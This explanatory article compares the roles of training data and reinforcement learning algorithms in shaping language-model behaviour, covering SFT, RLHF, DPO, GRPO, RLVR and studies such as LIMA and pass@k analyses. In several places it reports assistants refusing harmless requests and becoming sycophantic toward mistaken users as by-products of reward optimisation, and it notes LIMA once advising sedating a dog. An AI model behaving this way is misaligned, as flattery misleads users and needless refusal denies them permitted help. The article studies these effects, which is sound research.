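# Training data versus reinforcement learning algorithms as the main influence on language model behaviour

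## What is in dispute, and how an assistant model is trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Developers build them in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, fits the network to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training covers everything afterwards and turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone.

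Researchers disagree about which part of training most influences an assistant model's behaviour. Some hold that well-chosen data and sound training software matter more than the details of the reinforcement learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a model according to a score for its responses. Others point to cases in which optimising a model against such a score substantially changed its behaviour. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because "data matters most" can mean several different things. Distinguishing these meanings requires examining what each training stage takes as input and what it changes.

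### Supervised fine-tuning

Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model may not answer but continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because that extends the pattern. This example comes from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, who worked on several of the open models in this debate.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, deals with this by demonstration. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. A fixed template marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y^\star$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

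$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The loss is large when the demonstration is improbable under the model, so reducing it makes the demonstrated tokens more likely. SFT uses the same formula as pretraining but different data, and it counts only the response tokens so that the model does not learn to imitate users. After SFT, the model replies that the capital of France is Paris and then ends its response.

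This loss does not mark any response as bad. "Lyon" becomes less likely only because "Paris" becomes more likely and the probabilities must sum to one. A good paraphrase can become less likely for the same reason. The later stages add a way to distinguish wrong answers from good paraphrases.

### Preference pairs, reward models and the KL penalty

Preference optimisation begins with an annotator, either a person or another model, who compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. If both responses to the France prompt name Paris, but one adds three paragraphs on the city's history and the annotator prefers the shorter one, the pair contains information about how to answer but not about geography.

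Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for using such comparisons with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, it trains a separate reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, which gives a response $y$ a single score. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on each pair is

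$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the chosen response wins the comparison. A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of three about 95%. Training raises the score of the response the annotators picked relative to the score of the other response. The formula uses only the gap, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

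The last step of RLHF trains the assistant itself against the score. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over responses generated by the new model, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained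 on, and without a penalty the assistant may end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

The coefficient β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution, which makes its effect easy to see:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by one. With β = 1, the better response ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation, with the same data and the same reward model. The formula also shows how much the earlier stage still counts, since the optimum is a reweighting of responses that the reference model could already produce.

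### PPO, GRPO and DPO

No one can compute that solution directly, because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. The algorithms differ in how they approach it.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, works online. The model generates a fresh response (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes its tokens more or less likely according to their advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected outcome at each token. PPO also limits each update. If the limit is 20% and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10% when the model generated it, the update stops raising the probability once it passes 12%. The setup is heavy, with four models by Lambert's count in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: the one in training, the reference model, the reward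 model and the value model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model but keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers the France prompt eight times, and six correct answers get a reward of 1 while two wrong ones get 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and every token of a wrong one gets about −1.73.

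Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the rollouts. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how many times likelier a response is under the model in training than under the reference model. Substituting what is left, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, then gives

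$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the chosen response's probability, measured relative to the reference model, rises compared with the rejected response's. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

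DPO and PPO thus optimise the same objective but train on different text. DPO uses a stored set of pairs, so the model gets no feedback on what it would write now. PPO and GRPO score the model's current output at every step, including habits that appeared partway through training and that no annotator saw. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the fixed set may limit DPO's exploration. However, DPO is much simpler to run and takes much less compute.

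### Verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last. It keeps an algorithm such as GRPO but replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer. For the France prompt, the program would compare the final answer with "Paris" and return 1 or 0. For mathematics it compares the result with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. Lambert's textbook notes that many such training runs drop the KL penalty.

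This kind of check leaves little room for dispute, but it is narrow. A curt answer, a rambling one and a fawning one all earn a reward of 1 if they end in "Paris". Tone may change during RLVR, but the reward does not score it unless developers add another judge.

The emphasis on each training stage has changed over time. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes open recipes as mostly simple SFT in 2023, DPO in 2024 and RLVR within more complex pipelines in 2025, followed by training for multi-step agents in 2026. Every stage has come to use more compute, and RLVR's share has grown. A finding about which part of a 2023 recipe mattered most may therefore not apply to a 2026 recipe.

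### Where the data enters

Every stage of training needs data, including reinforcement learning. InstructGPT and Olmo 3 Think make a useful comparison. Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the model's training data for every stage.

| Stage | What people supply | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
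| SFT | Prompts with demonstrations | About 13,000 prompts, with responses by contractors | About 2.3 million examples, with responses by other models |
| Preference data | Responses in order of preference | Contractors' rankings for about 33,000 prompts, used to train a reward model | 200,000 pairs, used for DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a source of reward | About 31,000 prompts, scored by the reward model | Roughly 100,000 prompts, scored by automatic checks and a language model acting as judge |

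The prompts in the bottom row come without example answers for the assistant to copy, but they are still training data, because the choice of prompts determines what the model can learn. In GRPO, if the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, every response in the group receives the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups during training.

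Human judgement also enters through the reward. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and gave them detailed instructions. Where aims conflicted, helpfulness to the user came first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluation. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model trained on their rankings gives each response a single score that reflects both the instructions and the disagreements, and PPO then trains the assistant to produce responses that score higher.

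The judgement is harder to spot in Olmo 3 Think because nobody compared the two responses in each pair. The chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a related model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference set for the non-reasoning version, Olmo 3 Instruct, as a mix of 125,000 pairs built on that assumption, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 drawn from longer conversations.

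Even a base model may already have trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues included it, along with worked reasoning, in the last part of pretraining to prepare the model for later training. Some of what looks like the effect of a small SFT set may therefore come from pretraining.

### Three claims that people run together

One claim is that SFT determines most of the final assistant's behaviour and later stages only refine it. Its best-known precursor is *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, which argued that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a modest set of demonstrations should achieve most of the alignment. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert accepts that SFT is a necessary foundation but credits feedback on whole responses with making models richer and more flexible.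 The RLHF Book's chapter adds that later stages let a model recover from some noise in its SFT data. Testing the claim about SFT requires comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at the end of each stage.

A separate claim is that, within a training stage, the data matters more than the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues argue this for preference optimisation, ranking the quality of the preference data first and the choice between PPO and DPO second. Lambert likewise calls data the "largest determining factor" in the success of RLHF in his textbook. The two sources are not independent, because Lambert co-wrote the paper with Ivison. The natural test is to keep the starting model fixed and compare datasets using one algorithm, then compare algorithms using one dataset.

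The infrastructure claim is that the training software matters more than the data or the algorithm. An algorithm that takes a few lines of mathematics to state is implemented as a large distributed program, and Lambert warns that the hardest bugs are silent implementation mistakes, such as applying the loss to the wrong tokens. Large reinforcement learning runs also generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. A test of this claim would change only the implementation and keep the data and the stated algorithm fixed.

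Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. If better preference pairs improve a model a great deal while PPO and DPO perform almost equally well, that supports the claim that data matters more than the algorithm. But it also undermines the claim that SFT matters more than later training, because training on preference pairs comes after SFT.

Data and algorithm are hard to separate. *DeepSeekMath* splits every training method into a source of data, a reward function and an algorithm that turns the two into an update. In this scheme, SFT uses selected demonstrations, DPO uses responses sampled from the SFT model, and PPO and GRPO use responses from the model as it currently stands. Replacing DPO with PPO therefore changes the data along with the algorithm. If PPO then does better, the improvement could be attributed to either the algorithm or the fresh, on-policy data. *Supervised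 Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction even less clear by rewriting SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning in which only the stored demonstration earns any reward. A claim that data matters more is hard to assess until its proponent says whether the model's own rollouts count as data or as part of the algorithm.

### Quality and behaviour

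The claims also need to specify which outcome they are about. This is usually average quality, measured as the mean score over a set of benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and knowledge. It can also be a particular behaviour, such as how often the model refuses, what tone it takes, or whether it shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

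The France prompt shows how these can vary independently. Two models may both answer "Paris" and score the same on a geography test. If the user then adds, "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon," one model may politely repeat that it is Paris, while the other apologises and agrees. A benchmark that omits the user's reply cannot measure this difference. Conversely, a model can become much better at mathematics and still refuse exactly the same requests as before.

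This limits what some of the best-known comparisons can establish. Ivison and colleagues use eleven benchmarks, one of which tests for needless refusals of harmless requests, but none tests whether the model gives way to a mistaken user. A ranking of data above algorithm on the average of these benchmarks could be right without showing which of the two makes a model sycophantic.

Those who stress the influence of optimisation are mostly concerned with behaviour. Lambert's lecture lists wordiness, sycophancy and over-refusal (such as declining to explain how to kill a Linux process) among the results of optimising too hard for a reward that only approximates what people want. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* argues that preference optimisation can pass on sycophantic agreement even when the data are neutral. If so, careful curation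 may not be enough, because a curator who checked the preference pairs for flattery might find nothing to remove.

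## The view that post-training draws out what the base model already holds

In a June 2023 blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker claimed that a model's dataset alone determines its behaviour. Betker had trained many generative models during almost a year at OpenAI and kept noticing how similar the results were. With the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time, almost every model ended up behaving the same way. The examples in the post are image generators. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, produced the same images whether they used convolutional networks or transformers. Models that generate a picture piece by piece produced the same images too. Betker concluded that architecture, optimiser and training settings only affect how efficiently a model comes to approximate its data, and that names such as "ChatGPT" and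 "Claude" really refer to datasets.

The post reports one practitioner's experience and contains no measurements. It also concerns models trained to imitate a dataset, where some convergence is unsurprising because every architecture is trained toward the same target. In reinforcement learning, the target also depends on the reward. The exact solution given earlier for the RLHF objective depends on the reward, β and the reference model, so two developers who start from the same base model and use the same prompts can still produce different assistants with a different reward or β. Betker's claim covers that case only if the reward counts as data.

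A narrower claim is easier to test. It holds that pretraining gives a model its abilities and that post-training merely draws them out.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

A month before Betker's post, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure, in *LIMA*, how much post-training a strong base model needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without preference data or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of answer, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

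Crowd workers compared LIMA's response to each of 300 new prompts with a rival model's, and picked the better one or declared a tie. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the results were similar, and it preferred LIMA's response to its own in 19% of cases.

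Smaller experiments supported the same view. On a version with 7 billion parameters, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples brought no improvement. The original training set contained no conversations, and in test chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46.

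Zhou and colleagues saw these results as strong support for the claim that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and can learn the right format from a few examples. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The comparisons support this unevenly. The cleanest is with Alpaca 65B, which had the same base model as LIMA but was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, which is good evidence that careful selection can beat quantity. The comparison with DaVinci003 is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the two models differed in both base model and post-training. The 43% against GPT-4 includes ties, and GPT-4 was generally ahead. Raters may also have missed factual mistakes, which are harder to spot than tone or structure when reading one answer to an open-ended request.

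### Style without ability, and gains that continue

In the same month as LIMA, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score fell from 20% to 15% after the fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

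The imitation model learned mainly ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The answers became more confident but no more accurate, and raters without expert knowledge often could not tell.

This weakens LIMA's evidence more than its conclusion. Gudibande and colleagues agreed that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities, and they recommended building better base models over collecting more imitation data. But one of their results complicates this view, because it showed that narrow data could improve a narrow ability even though broad data had not. When they trained the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%.

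Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) followed up that kind of result in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* by fine-tuning base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 4, for instance, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.19. The gain per added example shrank, but accuracy kept rising past a thousand examples within the range tested.

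They also compared LIMA's recipe with a specialised one of the same size. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 14.7% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 examples from GSM8K's own training set. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses on those problems 84.4% of the time. An analysis of the mistakes explains why accuracy and the judge's preference differed. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training data grew.

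In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended and wrote questions that required a further reasoning step, such as naming the father of the artist with the year's most-streamed song. After training on the events, the base model answered 37% correctly. A copy that was first trained on multi-step questions containing no recent facts answered 55% correctly. With the relevant event in the prompt, the figures were 34% and 71%. Post-training therefore improved the model's ability to use new information, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

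These results don't show that the skill came from post-training alone. A model might have picked up the skill from the web but need thousands of examples to apply it reliably. The scaling curves give some support to this explanation, because a base model that was better at a task stayed better at every amount of fine-tuning data. But the experiments do refute the combined claim that post-training teaches only style and that a few examples are enough.

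### The hypothesis restated as program length

The original hypothesis never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format", so supporters and critics could both cite the same results as evidence. Researchers still use it. For example, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) draw on it in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* to argue that SFT should give more weight to a few informative tokens. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues proposed a measurable version in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

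Their central quantity is the length of a computer program. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, the task's complexity is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to handle English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. If the program can also use the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model, without counting them towards its length, the shortest program may be little more than a good prompt. The length of this shortest program is the conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The restated hypothesis is that for many tasks of practical interest $C(T_\delta)$ is high but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is low.

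No one can compute these minimum lengths, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program: some contain a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, some contain compressed training data and fine-tune the model when they run, and some contain a small set of extra weights to attach to the model. People had previously cited few examples, few changed weights and clever prompts as separate evidence that alignment is superficial. Measuring all three in bits makes them comparable. Prompts worked best in the shortest programs, training data in medium-length ones and extra weights in the longest.

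The tests used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The main results used each model after its first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this was before developers mixed in instruction data, so such data cannot explain the results. The models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly larger than 1.25 megabytes, compared with the terabytes used in pretraining.

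The researchers then compared checkpoints. With programs of any length, the best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, but its more striking effect was to shorten the programs needed. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while for the post-trained models anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of that effect may be due to the developers of both models including training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so the researchers ran two further tasks to check.

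This version preserves much of the view. It gives a clear meaning to the claim that pretraining supplies most of the information behind a skill, and it fits the results of Raghavendra and colleagues because its definition includes the target score. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, and the largest programs barely improved on that. Getting close to a good score can take little information even if the last few points would require far more.

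The restatement leaves out other parts of the original idea. Program length does not separate style from skill, so a short program is no evidence that only the format changed. The measure also does not count the compute used to find the program, so a training run that used a great deal of compute could produce a short program and still count as superficial. One result also fits the hypothesis badly, because SmolLM3 reached its best pretrained score on GSM8K only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself (3 billion weights at two bytes each).

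### Pass@k and the limits of RLVR

The experiments described so far used supervised fine-tuning or prompts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is harder for this view to explain, because it has produced large gains in mathematics and coding without example answers to copy. Either the model is learning to solve new problems, or it is becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

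The usual way to tell these apart is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. To estimate it, researchers generate a larger number $n$ of responses to each problem, count the correct ones $c$, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ would include one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 1 of 10 samples is correct, pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@5 is 0.5, because half of all random draws of five include the correct sample. A benchmark score is the average of these values over all problems.

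A model can improve at small $k$ and get worse at large $k$. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 drops from about 99% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, coding and problems with images. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, drawing as many as 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models won at small $k$, but the models they had started from caught up and then overtook them, often somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion base model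 led by about 9 points at 128 samples. In a controlled run with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the gap opened gradually:

| Training with GRPO | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

These scores are for competition-style problems that the model had not trained on. The score at one attempt rose mostly early in training, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. Training on the same problems with five other algorithms also left pass@256 close to its starting value.

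A base model given hundreds of attempts could sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 5 of the 6 they could judge on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Correct programs are harder to guess, since they have to pass every test, and the curves for coding looked much the same.

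They also compared which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that its RLVR-trained version solved. In a listed sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. By contrast, distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning) raised the whole curve above the base model's.

Much of this follows from how GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a problem on which all its responses fail. Training can only reinforce solutions the model samples, and as the model concentrates on those, it may stop producing some of the rarer ones.

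### Longer training, outside help and the results of 2026

One reply is that the runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that longer training did let a model solve problems that its base model could not. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the result as mixed, with the model's abilities continuing to expand on some difficult coding tasks and on tasks unlike the training data, but levelling off on others.

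*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate paper on prolonged training, describes a run in which the score on a coding benchmark suddenly collapsed when training continued under the same settings. In other runs, progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The remedy was to reset the optimiser and replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. The KL penalty then penalises divergence from that copy rather than from the original starting point, so a series of resets can carry a model much further from its base than a single run with a fixed reference would.

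A second reply accepts the diagnosis and supplies what the base model lacks. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each model 256 times per problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. They chose 20 near the limit of what the model could solve, had a teacher model write worked solutions, fine-tuned on those and then ran ordinary GRPO. They went through this process three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. A few examples seem to have let the models learn from problems they had solved too rarely for reward alone to help. But the new solutions came from a teacher, so the experiment does not show that reward created them. If anything, it shows how much a small amount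 of well-chosen data can help reinforcement learning.

The most recent studies mostly find that RLVR selects among abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model solved after training but had failed before it when always choosing the most likely next token. Before training, the model could still solve each problem at least once in 64 attempts with random sampling. However, the paper also reports that longer training modestly improves reasoning if the model has room to improve.

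*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a base model sometimes fails only because it reaches the test's token limit, which pass@1 doesn't show. The paper splits the gains from RL into finishing within the limit, answering more reliably and solving new problems, and finds that the last is rare. It counts a problem as new only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong. This test is fairly generous, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will miss it eight times in a row about two times in three. Some of the "new" problems were therefore probably within the base model's reach, so their rarity is stronger evidence that RL mostly draws out what the base model already holds.

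Researchers agree less on how the selection works. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which starting a Qwen3 response with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning (RL). Based on its own tests on hard competition problems, it credits RL with "a few decisions the base model would not make". *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes RL as shifting a model's preferences among reasoning strategies, which helps on some tasks but suppresses strategies that other tasks need. Whether the range of solvable problems grew or shrank depended on the training data, the benchmark and the base model.

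*Where RL Breaks* (2026) still calls the question contested, with good reason. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when few answers are possible, a model sampled many times can reach the correct one by chance, so pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can reason its way to. Much of the evidence also comes from fairly small open models answering one question at a time. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that agents which act over many turns and get feedback from their environment might find solutions that the base model would not. Developers now train agents this way, and single-answer tests provide little evidence about the results.

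### What it means for a behaviour to be there already

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense no response is new to it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, replace this strict sense with "accessible support", meaning the behaviours a model can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours within that set more likely, while creation adds new ones to it. Both SFT and reinforcement learning can do either, depending on where the responses come from. SFT on the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning, for example, may pass on behaviour that the model being fine-tuned would never have sampled.

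Their argument borrows the idea of free energy from physics. They treat post-training as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[E(x, y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p_0\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's distribution over responses, $q$ is the distribution after training, and the energy $E$ is low for responses that the training favours. For reinforcement learning the energy is the negative of the reward, which gives back the RLHF objective with its sign reversed. For SFT it is

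$$E_{\text{SFT}}(x, y) = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

so a response has low energy if it is more common among the demonstrations than in the base model's output. In both cases the best distribution is a reweighted version of the base model's. The description breaks down when the demonstrations contain something to which the base model gives practically no probability, because the ratio then grows without limit. Li and Liu place the boundary between elicitation and creation there.

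They distinguish four situations. If the base model already does something regularly, training only has to stabilise it. If the model does it rarely, training can make it common, and the jump in benchmark scores is easy to mistake for a new ability. The 29 GSM8K problems are an example. If the behaviour requires a long series of unlikely steps, the model needs search, tools or feedback along the way to reach it. In the fourth situation, the model can't reach the behaviour at all without new information.

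The paper is a position piece with no experiments, and it offers no single method for measuring accessible support. Whether a solution counts as accessible depends on how many samples are drawn. A problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts is probably accessible with 1,000 samples but probably not with 100. It also depends on who is sampling. A researcher with an answer key can pick out the one good response in 500, but a user who asks once will almost certainly get a bad one. If post-training makes the model reliable on that problem, the model can do something for that user that its base model could not.

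The elicitation view explains less about a model's conduct than about its abilities, and post-training that adds almost no ability may still change conduct in ways that matter a great deal to users. Even LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 in which the assistant fully or partly declined a harmful or offensive request. The resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though it recommended a sedative to someone who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog. The imitation models of Gudibande and colleagues gained little knowledge from ChatGPT's conversations, but they learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did, and their output became less toxic.

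The mathematics allows for very large changes of this kind. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the solution for reinforcement learning implies

$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a user insists that the capital of France is Lyon. The reference model agrees once in 1,000 times and otherwise repeats that it is Paris, but the reward scores agreeing one point higher. The optimised model agrees about 13% of the time with β = 0.2 and about 96% of the time with β = 0.1. The base model, prompts and reward are the same in both cases, and both answers were available from the start. The elicitation view is compatible with either result, so it cannot predict which one a developer will get.

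## The view that preference data matters more than the algorithm

A reward like the one in the Lyon example usually comes from preference data, so it is higher for agreeable answers if the annotators preferred them. Many practitioners therefore conclude that the preference pairs matter more than the algorithm that learns from them.

### Lambert's account of frontier recipes

Lambert argued for this view in a 2024 post on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, after Meta, Nvidia and Apple had published details of their post-training. The companies had converged on a similar recipe, and Lambert drew four assumptions from it: synthetic data can be better than human data, especially for demonstrations of hard tasks; RLHF can scale much further than instruction tuning; producing the best model takes several rounds of generating responses and training on them; and data filtering is the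 most important part of training.

Lambert advised readers not to fixate on the algorithms. Meta's Llama 3 team used rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping the one a reward model scores highest), followed by SFT and DPO, and repeated the process six times. A member of the team said this worked best in tests and was simple enough for the people working on coding or mathematics to add their data to the same process. Lambert saw most choices of algorithm as similarly practical decisions, but still thought that online methods such as PPO could ultimately achieve better results than DPO.

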